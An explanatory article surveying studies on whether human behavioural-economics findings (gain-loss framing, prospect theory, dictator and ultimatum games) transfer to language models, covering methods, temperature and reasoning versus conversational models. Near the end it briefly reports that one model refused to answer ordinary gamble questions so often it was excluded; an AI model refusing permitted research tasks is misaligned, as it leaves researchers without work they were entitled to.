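# When Human Behavioural Economics Findings Fail to Transfer to Language Models

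## What would it mean for a human finding to transfer to a language model?

Behavioural economics studies how people make economic choices in practice, including how they save, share, bargain, gamble and sometimes cheat. It compares them with *homo economicus*, the imaginary person of economic theory, who has settled preferences, calculates correctly and takes the best option available. Real people depart from this ideal, often in predictable ways, and economists and psychologists have spent decades building experiments that show how. In recent years researchers have run the same experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Some of the human results also appear in the models and others do not. Counting them is hard because "the model behaves like a person" can mean several things, and a model can behave like a person in one sense but not in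 the others.

### The experiments

A typical behavioural experiment assigns participants to conditions at random, so that a difference between the groups comes from what the researchers varied and not from who was in each group. It pays participants according to their choices, so that a careless or flattering answer costs them money. It also compares those choices with a rational benchmark, such as expected value, which is the sum of each possible payoff multiplied by its probability. A ticket that pays $25 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $2.50. One participant who prefers the ticket to $4 in cash may just enjoy gambling, but if most participants overpay for small chances of winning and underpay for large ones, researchers have a pattern to explain.

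Economists also have some rules of their own for experiments. Experimenters should not deceive participants, and they should word the instructions neutrally and check that everyone has understood them. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) collects these rules from the field's textbooks and surveys.

Payment and random assignment work differently when the participant is a model. A model cannot spend money, so researchers can only describe payment in the instructions, and six of the twelve published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed did not do even that. Changing one detail of a prompt can also change how the model treats details that were meant to stay fixed. This complicates random assignment, which otherwise looks easier because one model can face every condition in separate conversations, with no memory of the others. Lin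 (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes a pricing experiment by Gui and Toubia in which a model treated a price of $8 instead of $5 as a sign that competitors' prices had changed too. Simulated demand then rose with the price at first, which would not be expected of real customers.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation. A series of these draws produces an answer such as "I would give $25".

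A setting called temperature controls how the software draws each token. At temperature zero it always takes the most probable one. Raising the temperature from 1 to $T$ replaces each probability $p$ with $p^{1/T}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model at temperature 1 has a 99 percent chance of answering "25" and a 1 percent chance of answering "0". At temperature 2, a high setting, "25" still has about a 91 percent chance. Default temperatures also differ between models. Wang and colleagues list 1 for GPT-4o, 0.3 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.6 for a small Llama model and 0.7 for a small Qwen model, so two teams that used "the default" may have sampled quite differently.

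Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which includes ordinary people haggling and complaining about prices as well as published economics papers. They then shape it into a helpful assistant through post-training, in which it imitates good answers that people wrote and is adjusted towards answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). The company or researcher who runs the finished model can add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Experimenters often use the system prompt to assign the model a role, such as a mathematician or a conservative voter.

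Models also differ in what they write before they answer. Any model may write out step-by-step reasoning, also called chain of thought, if the prompt asks for it. Without such a prompt, a conversational model answers directly, whereas a reasoning model has been trained to reason at length first. Much of the early literature tested only conversational models. Zhang, Zhang and Zhao (2025), in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*, did so on purpose, leaving optional reasoning modes off so that hidden reasoning would not confound the comparison between models. Results from such a study may not hold for a reasoning model, even one from the same developer. Equating the two types of model with the fast intuition and slower deliberation of dual-process theory in psychology would require separate evidence.

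### Surrogate or subject

Researchers run these experiments for two reasons. Some use the model as a human surrogate, replacing human participants, to predict what people would do. Others want to know how the model itself behaves, an aim that *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) links to behavioural experiments on animals. *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants* (2026) points out that whether a model has to resemble people depends on whether the researcher is making a claim about people or about the model.

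The same result can be good or bad, depending on what the model is used for. A model that always picks the option with the highest expected value, however the experimenter words the choice, would be a poor surrogate for shoppers but quite possibly a good system to put in charge of a purchasing budget. A developer who assumed that it shared the shoppers' weaknesses would be guarding against mistakes the model doesn't make.

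In January 2023, the MIT economist John Horton gave the idea of using language models as surrogates for people its best-known name, *homo silicus*. He observed that economists already give an artificial person, *homo economicus*, a budget, information and preferences, and deduce what it would do. A researcher could give a language model the same things in plain English, then run it to see what it does. Horton tried this with GPT-3 on four published studies, and the answers were often qualitatively similar to the human ones.

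*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) originally used GPT-3, but its latest version, from February 2026, uses dozens of newer models instead. One experiment adapts a 1986 survey by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, in which about 82 percent of people said it was unfair or very unfair for a hardware store to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. Horton and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge four price rises under six political identities, and collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations. GPT-4 objected more when given a left-leaning identity and, under almost every identity, when the price rise was larger. In about half of the combinations, all 100 answers were the same.

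They claim less for the method than its reputation suggests. They write that they "recapitulate" experiments, avoiding the word "replicate", and they liken simulation more to economic theory than to data collection. They hold that conclusions about people still need to be confirmed with people. They also consider the study of models as subjects worthwhile, but set it aside as a separate project.

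### Four tests of transfer

A human finding transfers when a model shows the same effect. "Same" can mean any of the following:

1. *Direction.* Whatever moves people's choices one way moves the model's answers the same way.
2. *Size.* It moves them about as far.
3. *Spread.* The model's answers vary as people's do, with the same clusters and the same share at the extremes.
4. *Process.* What produces the answer in the model works like what produces it in people.

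In an invented example, 100 people each divide $100 with a stranger. Fifty give nothing and fifty give $50. A researcher then runs a model 100 times, and it gives $25 every time. The model's average matches the human average, even though no person gave $25.

In the treatment condition, the experimenter tells everyone that the stranger will learn their name, and ten of the people who would have given nothing give $50 instead. The human average rises to $30, and the model gives $30 on every run. The model matches the direction and size of the human effect exactly, but its answers show none of the human spread. The process also looks wrong, because ten people raised their gift by $50 and the other ninety changed nothing, while the model raised every answer by $5.

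The Wasserstein distance is a standard measure of the gap in spread. It is roughly the average amount the answers in one group would have to shift to match those in the other. Here, the distance between the model's answers and the people's is $25 before the treatment. A program that picked amounts evenly at random between $0 and $50 would have a distance of $12.50, half that of the model, even though the model's average was exactly right.

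Zhang and colleagues gave conversational models nine experiments on business decisions such as stocking, bidding and forecasting. The models often reproduced the direction and statistical significance of the human effects, but the distributions of their answers frequently differed from the human ones, largely because the amount of variation was wrong. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, found 52 empirical papers that applied surrogate predictions. Of these, 35 checked only averages, which would not reveal a mismatch in variation. In three of the four datasets they reanalysed, the typical spread of the model's answers was 0.63, 0.58 and 0.49 of the human spread. In the fourth, an election survey, it was 0.99, so models' answers often vary less than people's, but not always.

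An effect can be larger or smaller in a language model than in people. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and a Llama model to judge, from sentences containing "even" or "only", how able the person described was. On a five-point scale, ratings for the two words differed by 2.2 points among people and by 3.6 points in the model. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to simulate participants in two experiments that told people how many of their compatriots supported action on climate change. Human participants' beliefs about what others think shifted by 0.351 standard deviations, while the simulated participants' beliefs shifted by 0.065.

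A model can score well on some measures of "human-likeness" without matching the distribution of human answers. One popular measure, a kind of Turing test, checks whether a model's answer is at least as probable among people as a randomly chosen human answer. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that a model maximises this score by always giving the most common human answer. That may be why the language models in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) did better on the Turing test than specialised decision models, although the specialised models came closer to the full human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons.

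Process is the hardest of the four to establish, because it can't be inferred from a model's answers alone. People take different risks after a loss they have realized than after one that exists only on paper, a pattern economists call the realization effect. In a text experiment, the two losses differ only in wording. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a model reacting only to the wording could appear to show the effect without any internal equivalent of the mental accounts that explain it in people. One check is to alter a detail that should not matter. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites a test of whether GPT-4 could track a character's false belief, in which accuracy fell from 97.5 percent to zero when the object was on a box instead of in it. For the strongest claims, Lin asks researchers to disable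 or edit the suspected mechanism inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes.

How closely a model needs to match people depends on the researcher's purpose. Matching the direction of an effect may be enough for someone choosing which of ten experiments to run on people. A researcher who wants to know how many people will give nothing also needs the spread of responses to match. The underlying process matters most for predicting a model's behaviour in untested situations, because a model that gives the same answers as people for different reasons may not keep doing so.

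### Why a hundred runs are not a hundred people

When a researcher runs a model 100 times and reports "n = 100", all the runs share one set of trained weights and one prompt. More runs give a more precise estimate of how that model responds to that wording, but they don't add participants. Lin gives the example of analysing 1,000 answers generated at temperature 1 as if they came from 1,000 independent participants, which makes the confidence intervals far too narrow.

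Sometimes a model's answers don't vary. Brousse and Radpour ran each sentence through their model 20 times at temperature 1, and it gave every "only" sentence the top rating on every run. The usual effect size can't be calculated in such cases, because its formula divides the difference between two conditions by the standard deviation. In the invented example, the human effect is $5 divided by about $25, or 0.2, while the model's would be $5 divided by zero. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that an earlier team had this problem with GPT-3.5.

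The evidence is divided on whether a higher temperature brings a model's answers closer to the human distribution. Brousse and Radpour raised it to 2.0 and the answers hardly changed, while Zhang and colleagues brought their models closer to the human distributions by tuning temperature and related settings. The two results are compatible, since temperature can only spread probability over answers that already have some. Even if the tuning were perfect, the variation would still differ in kind. If 50 runs gave $0 and 50 gave $50, chance would determine which runs gave which, whereas a person who gives nothing today will probably give little next month. In one dataset where people answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart, Ahn and colleagues estimate that 61 percent of the variance in how individuals differed from the average was stable.

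Horton and colleagues accept that a language model is a single model, and they use personas to create variety. Personas do make simulated participants differ from one another, but so far the participants only weakly resemble particular people. Across 18 studies that Ahn and colleagues examined, GPT-4.1 with an empty persona accounted for 0.1 percent of the variation in how people departed from the average answer. Demographic details raised this to 2.2 percent, and a full record of the person's earlier survey answers raised it to 4.4 percent. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), simulated copies of individuals closely reproduced the average effect of a framing experiment, but the correlation between the copies and the people they simulated was near zero.

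### How firm is the human result?

A simulation can match a human finding without reproducing any effect if the human effect is small enough. Shao and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary participant who ignores the treatment, so that its effect is exactly zero. Suppose that people showed an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.05, and that a researcher accepts any simulation shown to lie within 0.20 of the human effect. The test adds 1.645 standard errors to the 0.05 gap between the human effect and zero, which gives about 0.13, so the imaginary participant passes. When Shao and colleagues applied this check to GPT-4's predictions for a large archive of survey experiments, they found that predicting zero would also have produced 42 of its 58 matches.

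If a model shows no sign of an effect that one small study found in people, the model may lack a human tendency, or people may never have had it. Even when a human effect is real, researchers may disagree about what it means. Ryan Oprea reported in 2024 that people misprice lotteries in the familiar way even when he removed the risk by paying them the average of all the outcomes. Banki and colleagues reply that the participants misread the instructions and thought they still faced a lottery. The more capable models that Horton and colleagues tested mostly gave the expected value both with and without risk. If Oprea is right, those models lack a human response to complexity. If his critics are right, the models' answers in the riskless version may show only that they read the instructions correctly.

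Even a well-studied human result may be a range of values. Wang and colleagues scored how consistently models' choices served some goal, whatever it was, when dividing a budget between two risky accounts, with 1 as perfect consistency. Llama scored 0.953, which is significantly worse than their human comparison sample but within the range of published human averages, 0.881 to 0.980.

Zhang and colleagues used more reliable human findings. Their nine experiments came from a replication project at the journal *Management Science*, in which several independent teams repeated each study with large samples in different places and reportedly got results consistent with each other and with the originals. If a model fails to reproduce one of those effects, the problem is more likely to be with the model than with the human finding.

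## Do models react to gain and loss wording as people do?

In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans, and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths: 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

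In the first version, 72 percent of people chose the certain programme, and in the second, 22 percent did. The framing gap is the share of people who choose the safe option under gain wording minus the share who choose it under loss wording. Here it is 50 percentage points, and it would be zero if the wording made no difference.

In the disease problem, the gamble saves 200 people on average, the same number as the safe programme. A language model that chooses by expected value therefore needs some other way to decide between them.

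### What prospect theory says

Kahneman and Tversky had already published an explanation, prospect theory, in 1979. In their account people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, such as what they have now, and each further unit matters less than the one before. A common form of the theory gives an outcome $x$ the value

$$v(x)=\begin{cases}x^{\sigma} & \text{if } x\ge 0\\ -\lambda(-x)^{\sigma} & \text{if } x<0\end{cases}$$

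where $\sigma$ is usually below 1, which makes the curve flatten out, and $\lambda$ is usually above 1, which makes a loss hurt more than an equal gain pleases.

Setting $\sigma = 0.5$ makes value a square root, which exaggerates the curve but keeps the arithmetic easy. With gain wording, the reference point is that everyone dies. Saving 200 people is worth $\sqrt{200} \approx 14.1$, and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth $\sqrt{600}/3 \approx 8.2$, so the safe programme has the higher value. With loss wording, the reference point is that everyone lives. Losing 400 people is worth $-20\lambda$, and a two-in-three chance of losing 600 is worth about $-16.3\lambda$, so the gamble is less bad.

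The reversal comes entirely from the flattening of the curve. It doesn't depend on losses weighing more than gains, because every outcome in the second version is a loss, so $\lambda$ multiplies both options and cancels out. The full theory also includes the way people distort probabilities, but that isn't needed to explain the reversal.

Anton Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of many framing studies found a reliable effect in people, although its size depended on how the task was designed. So there is no single human effect size to compare models with, and the 50-point figure comes from one famous experiment.

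### Models that answer directly

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) is the closest recent test on language models. Its four scenarios (an outbreak, a threatened reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire) had the same structure as the disease problem. Each put 600 units at risk, such as 600 people or $600,000. The safe option saved a third of them, and the gamble saved all or none. Two scenarios gave the gamble a one-in-three chance of success, and the other two gave the chance as a range of 10 to 50 percent. Every scenario had a gain version and a loss version.

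Six models made 11,519 choices, all without reasoning first. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so they are well behind the best of late 2026. Before choosing, a model could sometimes open up to two, three or four of seven information cards about the two options. The table gives the results for the original wording, with 120 runs for each version at each limit. Gaps are in percentage points, calculated before rounding.

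| Model | Safe choices without cards: gain / loss wording | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% / 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% / 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% / 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% / 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 100% / 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

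Without cards, all six models show an effect in the same direction as people do, but its size ranges from about half the 1981 figure to more than one and a half times it. The spread of answers also looks wrong, since more than a quarter of the people in 1981 gambled even under gain wording, whereas GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o never did. GPT-4o's gap of 41 points is fairly close to the human 50, but its share of sure choices fell from 100 to 59 percent, while the human share fell from 72 to 22.

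The results also depended on how each scenario was phrased. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario, keeping the numbers and the gain or loss wording the same. Depending on the model, the gap without cards varied by 7 to 50 points across phrasings. A study that used only one phrasing could have reported quite a different gap for the same model.

### What the information cards changed

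The cards covered cost, benefits, timing, reliability, the worst case, side effects and who would be affected. When the limit was two cards, every model showed a smaller gap than it did without cards. This may be because a better-informed model pays less attention to wording, but the design allows at least three other explanations.

One possible explanation is that most of the cards counted against the gamble, for instance because its effects came later or its failure hurt more people. The models usually opened the cards on the worst case and reliability, which restate the gamble's dangers. Under gain wording, the models already chose the safe option nearly every time, so a push towards safety could raise the safe share much only under loss wording. That would shrink the gap even if the models were as sensitive to wording as before.

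The cards also described outcomes in both ways. The benefits card listed what each option would save and the worst-case card listed what it would lose, so a model that opened both saw both wordings. Finally, adding cards changed the format from a single turn to one in which the model first chose which cards to open and then answered.

Comparing two cards with four avoids the change of format. With four cards instead of two, the gap fell further in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 and by 30 in GPT-4o-mini. Under loss wording, GPT-4o-mini chose the safe option less often as it read more cards, even though the cards favoured safety, so a simple push towards the safe option can't explain the change.

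In GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, almost all of the gap that remained with cards came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. In every other scenario, both models chose it at least 96.7 percent of the time. The outbreak scenario is the closest to the 1981 original, so the models may have seen similar text in training, or the explicit mention of death may have affected their choices. The two versions also may not read as exactly equivalent, because the gain version says that 200 people will be saved but does not mention the other 400.

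Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the four original scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open as many as four cards before each decision. When they had opened no cards or one, the students chose the safe option 69 percent of the time in the gain scenarios and 49 percent in the loss scenarios, a difference of 19 points. After two or three cards, they chose it 4 points less often in the gain scenarios than in the loss scenarios, and after four cards, 6 points more often, but both of these differences had wide margins of error.

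The comparison with the models is weak, even though these numbers resemble the models' pattern. Every student saw the outbreak and the fund first, always as gains, and then the storm and the wildfire, always as losses, so the 19 points mix the effect of wording with the effects of topic and order. The students also chose how many cards to read. They opened all four in 54 percent of the gain decisions but only 34 percent of the later loss decisions, perhaps because they were getting tired. Those who read more may also have differed in other ways from those who read less. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore decline to compare the size of the human and model gaps, or to claim that reading cards reduced the framing effect in people.

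### A steady choice can hide a large effect

A model's choices may stay the same while the probabilities behind them change. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) could observe this directly because it tested Jev, a model from TypeSafe AI that outputs a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. The study ran the classic gain and loss problem and an edited version of it, 500 times for each wording.

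Jev's choices hardly changed with the wording. In the classic problem, it chose the certain option every time under gain wording and 97 percent of the time under loss wording, a framing gap of 3 points. In the edited problem, the gap was zero. But loss wording raised the average probability that Jev gave to the gamble by 34 points in the classic problem. In the edited problem, it lowered that probability by 11 points, the opposite of the human effect.

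Jev always selects its most probable option, much as a language model does at temperature zero. If it had drawn its answers at random according to its probabilities, the classic problem would have shown a framing gap of about 34 points. Part of an apparent difference between models can therefore come from how the software turns probabilities into answers. Shifts in probability can also matter in practice. Imperatrice and colleagues give the example of a customer-service system that handles a request automatically when the model is at least 80 percent sure and otherwise passes it to a person. A drop from 83 to 77 percent would send the request to a person even though the model's preferred answer stayed the same.

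The reversal in the edited problem is harder to interpret because there was only one edited version, and other edits might have given different results. Still, it is a reason to distrust any claim about a model's sensitivity to wording that is based only on the classic problem.

### Reasoning models

All of the models discussed so far answered without reasoning. Chandramouli and Gernand left out reasoning models because *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) had found them largely insensitive to gain and loss framing. Ge and colleagues tested 20 models and 360 people in the United States on three pairs of gambles. One pair was an 80 percent chance of 5,000 and a certain 3,500.

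The models fell into two groups. The reasoning models, which included GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, behaved much like a hypothetical player who always takes the option with the higher expected value, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The leading conversational models, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had correlations below 0.5 with that player. They also changed their answers when the experimenters swapped the order of the options or asked for an explanation. Neither group behaved much like people, and the highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

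Ge and colleagues also report that people were less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, which they call surprising. The way they measured framing may explain this result. Their loss version turned the winnings into losses, whereas the disease problem describes the same outcome in two ways. The pair above became an 80 percent chance of losing 5,000 or a certain loss of 3,500. They counted a participant as consistent if it preferred an option as a gain but avoided it as a loss.

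Consider three players:

- One always follows expected value. It gambles in the gain version, where the gamble is worth 4,000 on average, and accepts the certain loss of 3,500 in the loss version. Its preference flips, so it scores as perfectly consistent.
- A second behaves as prospect theory describes. It takes the certain gain and gambles to avoid the certain loss. Its preference flips too, and it *also* scores as perfectly consistent.
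- A third plays safe both times. Its framing gap is zero, but it gets the lowest possible score.

So this score can't show whether a model reacts to gains and losses as people do, and it isn't comparable with the framing gaps in the table. The correlations with expected value are better evidence. A model that follows expected value gambles on the gain of 5,000 and accepts the certain loss, the reverse of what people typically do. The human tendency therefore did not transfer to the reasoning models on these gambles.

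Reasoning models might still react to the wording of the disease problem. In each of Ge and colleagues' three pairs, one option had a higher expected value, so a model could calculate which to choose. The options in the disease problem have equal expected values, so wording could affect the choice. None of the studies in this section gave both versions of the disease problem to a reasoning model.

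Ge and colleagues also fitted prospect theory to the choices, but the estimate of $\sigma$ for the human participants depended heavily on the version of the equations they used. With one version it was 0.87, close to the value for most of the leading models. With the standard version it was 0.04, which would mean that people value a gain of 5,000 only about 20 percent more than a gain of 50. Both versions fitted the average choices equally well. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that three pairs of gambles are too few to estimate the parameters reliably, so similar values for a model and for people would be weak evidence that they share the same risk attitude.

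### Is training in mathematics the cause?

Reasoning and conversational models from different companies differ in many ways, so Ge and colleagues compared related open-weight models to narrow down the cause. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaved like the other conversational models, while the version trained for mathematics behaved like the reasoning models. Two more pairs, from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families, showed the same difference. Ge and colleagues conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is a key factor.

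The explanation is plausible because a choice between gambles looks a lot like a school exercise on expected value, and a model trained on thousands of these exercises may well treat the gamble as another one. Asking for mathematics did not have the same effect on models without this training. When Ge and colleagues asked conversational models for a one-sentence explanation, most models' choices moved closer to expected value, but asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them back again.

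However, a reasoning model has had different training from its conversational sibling and also writes out its reasoning before it answers, so either could explain why the two behave differently. Olmo's developers built the conversational 7B model from an early checkpoint of the reasoning model, so it had already been through the first stage of reasoning training. It still behaved like a conversational model. Later training seems to have masked whatever that stage taught.

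Evidence on the other side comes from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. It tested fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, with built-in reasoning switched off, and the newer ones still came close to following expected value. This suggests that training had a lasting effect, although in some conditions the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Mathematics training is the best-supported explanation, but none of these studies isolated it by adding mathematics to a model's training while keeping everything else fixed.

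### When there is no sum to do

Reasoning models look much less consistent when people ask them for advice. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about consequential decisions in health, finance, education and careers, and consumer rights. Each described an action, such as starting a treatment, with a 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent chance of success. The gain wording gave the chance of success, and the loss wording gave the chance of failure. Seven models had to answer yes, no or uncertain.

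Switching between gain and loss wording changed the answer in 32.4 percent of 6,644 comparisons. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.6 percent. Nearly all of the changes were to or from "uncertain", and the most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording.

In a follow-up with three of the models and more conversational prompts, answers to the two wordings disagreed 34 percent of the time, while repeated answers to the same wording disagreed 7 percent of the time. Random variation therefore does not account for the effect of wording.

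GPT-4o-mini was the most sensitive model, changing its answer in 63 percent of comparisons. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their answers in 33 percent, though Gemini's figure fell to 14 percent in the conversational follow-up. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of the models that followed expected value closely in Ge and colleagues' gambles. The two findings about Gemini are consistent if wording affects reasoning models less when they can calculate an answer. In a choice between sums of money, a model can calculate which option has the higher expected value. It can't do the same for "Should I start this treatment, given a 40 percent chance of success?" because the scenario doesn't specify how much the person values success or fears failure.

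Zhang and colleagues' scenarios also use a different kind of framing from the disease problem. Psychologists distinguish between wording that changes which of two options people choose and wording that makes a single option sound better or worse, and these scenarios are closer to the second kind. Loss wording makes people more willing to gamble in the disease problem, but here it made the models more cautious about the action. The researchers had people rate the models' answers but did not test people on the scenarios, so there is no human figure to compare with the 32.4 percent.

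In the three-model follow-up, changes fell from 34.2 to 6.7 percent, about the level of random variation, when the prompt gave the chances of both success and failure. Telling the models to work out both probabilities and ignore the wording reduced changes only to 22.8 percent.

### Are newer models more human-like, or less?

Two large studies seem to give opposite answers. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested twelve non-reasoning models released between 2022 and 2024, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 2 and Llama 2 to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3. They asked sixteen classic questions, six about preferences and ten about beliefs, 100 times each. Preference questions concern what a person wants, such as whether they prefer a sure thing or a gamble. Belief questions concern what is likely to be true and usually have a correct answer.

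Larger or more advanced models gave more rational answers to the belief questions but less rational, more human-like answers to the preference questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten belief questions and mostly human-like answers to five of the six preference questions.

One of the preference questions, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, directly tests gain and loss wording. In the first scenario, the participant has received $1,000 and must choose between a certain $500 more and a 50 percent chance of $1,000 more. In the second, the participant has received $2,000 and must choose between a certain loss of $500 and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. The final amounts are the same in both scenarios, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain option in the first scenario and gamble in the second.

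GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro switched options between the gain and loss wordings in all 100 runs, a framing gap of 100 points. Llama 3 70B took the certain option both times in all 100 runs, a gap of zero. Both scenarios appeared in the same prompt, so the three models that switched could have compared the amounts, which were identical. The options also have equal expected values, as in the disease problem.

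Bini and colleagues tried to correct the models' answers. Asking the models to think like a rational investor raised the share of rational answers to the preference questions by about 4 percentage points. But on the three questions drawn from prospect theory, giving the models a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings and telling them to avoid the mistakes it described lowered the share of rational answers by about 29 points.

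Mikaelson and colleagues found movement in the other direction, towards *homo economicus*. In their basic test, a model chose between a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens and a gamble with an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, worth 10 tokens on average. They measured the payment at which the model switched from the gamble to the certain option. A lower switching point means the model is more risk-averse. Payments were in whole tokens, so a model that gambles when offered 9 tokens but accepts 10 has a switching point of about 9.5, which they count as risk-neutral. The switching point was 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

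Rewording a gamble also affected the newer models less. Mikaelson and colleagues worded the same gamble in dozens of ways, for example by replacing "50% chance" with "5 in 10 times". After they set aside the most variable fifth of the wordings, the switching points of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 did not move, and that of Gemini 3.8 Flash barely moved. The exception was Claude Opus 5, whose switching point shifted by nearly a whole token.

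Mikaelson and colleagues propose that newer models increasingly use expected value as a decision procedure, which would explain both trends. Expected value is the same however the question is worded, so a model that calculates it will answer consistently and be neutral towards risk. As evidence, they note that older models came closer to risk neutrality when the prompt made calculating easier, by presenting all the offers together or asking for step-by-step reasoning. The explanation also fits Ge and colleagues' finding that every leading model moved away from expected value when a list of past payoffs replaced the stated probabilities.

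Older models could already calculate expected value. Mikaelson and colleagues used two other language models to classify the written explanations for 13,538 choices that went against expected value, most of them in realistic stories. Most of the tested models had worked out the expected value in at least 93 percent of these cases but chosen the other option. Several older models often gave the story more weight than the numbers, while newer models more often ignored the story. Among choices that did follow expected value, the share of GPT explanations that never engaged with the story rose from 35 percent in GPT-4o to 93 percent in GPT-5.6. However, a model's written explanation may not reflect what produced its choice, so this is weaker evidence of how models choose than it looks.

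The trend towards expected value has limits, and not every developer's models follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when a gamble was worth $10 on average, but when the gamble was worth $10 million, it would accept a certain payment about 8 percent smaller. Both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash became cautious when investing teachers' pensions. Opus 5 was strongly risk-averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. In the pension scenario, it calculated that the riskier fund had the higher expected return, then argued that a shortfall would harm retired teachers who could not make up the loss. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused to answer so often that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of the main analysis.

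The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The most advanced models Bini and colleagues tested are among the oldest that Mikaelson and colleagues compared, or older than any of them. Models' preferences may have become more human-like until about 2024, then less human-like as training in reasoning became common. The studies also use different standards. Bini and colleagues count someone who always takes the certain $500 as rational, because a consistent dislike of risk is compatible with economic theory, while Mikaelson and colleagues count the same person as risk-averse.

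The studies also asked different questions. Mikaelson and colleagues mostly used even gambles over gains, and they expect models to show framing effects like those in people. Their results can't rule out that GPT-5.6 would switch between the $1,000 and $2,000 scenarios as GPT-4 did, particularly since the options in those scenarios have equal expected value. Putting Bini and colleagues' six preference questions to the models of late 2026 would be an easy way to find out.

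## Do models share money as people do in dictator games?

Economists often use the dictator game to study how people treat others. One player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to a second player, usually an anonymous stranger. A purely selfish dictator gives nothing, because giving only reduces the dictator's own payoff and the recipient can't refuse, retaliate or return the favour.

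In the ultimatum game, which Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced in 1982, a proposer offers to split a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive offer, so the proposer would make the smallest one. In practice, proposers offer around 40 percent on average, and responders often reject offers below 20 percent. Proposers may therefore make generous offers just to avoid rejection. The dictator game is a better measure of giving for its own sake because the recipient can't reject the split.

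### What people give

*Dictator games* (Engel, 2011) combined the results of more than a hundred experiments. People gave about 28 percent of the money on average, but few gave close to that amount. A little over a third gave nothing, about one in six gave exactly half, and about one in twenty gave everything.

How much people give also depends on the details of the experiment. Engel estimated that, other things being equal, dictators who had earned the money gave about 17 percentage points less, and recipients who seemed deserving got about 9 points more. Zhang and Ortmann re-analysed Engel's data in 2014 and confirmed most of the results, but they found that dictators gave less when they could also take money from the recipient. Engel had found no significant effect of that option. The 28 percent is therefore an average over many different games, and a model that gives more or less than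 that in one particular game may still be giving what people would give in it.

### Why early models gave half

In 2024 Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker reported that GPT-3.5 tended to give away half of its money, which they interpreted as fairness. The same year, Qiaozhu Mei and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people in several games. According to the summary in *Homo-silicus* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2025), many of the models' choices passed a Turing test, but they were less varied and more generous than human choices.

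Common human answers score well on such a test, so it is easy to pass in this game. By Engel's figures, a model that always gave half would pass about 64 percent of the time, because the only more common human choice is to give nothing.

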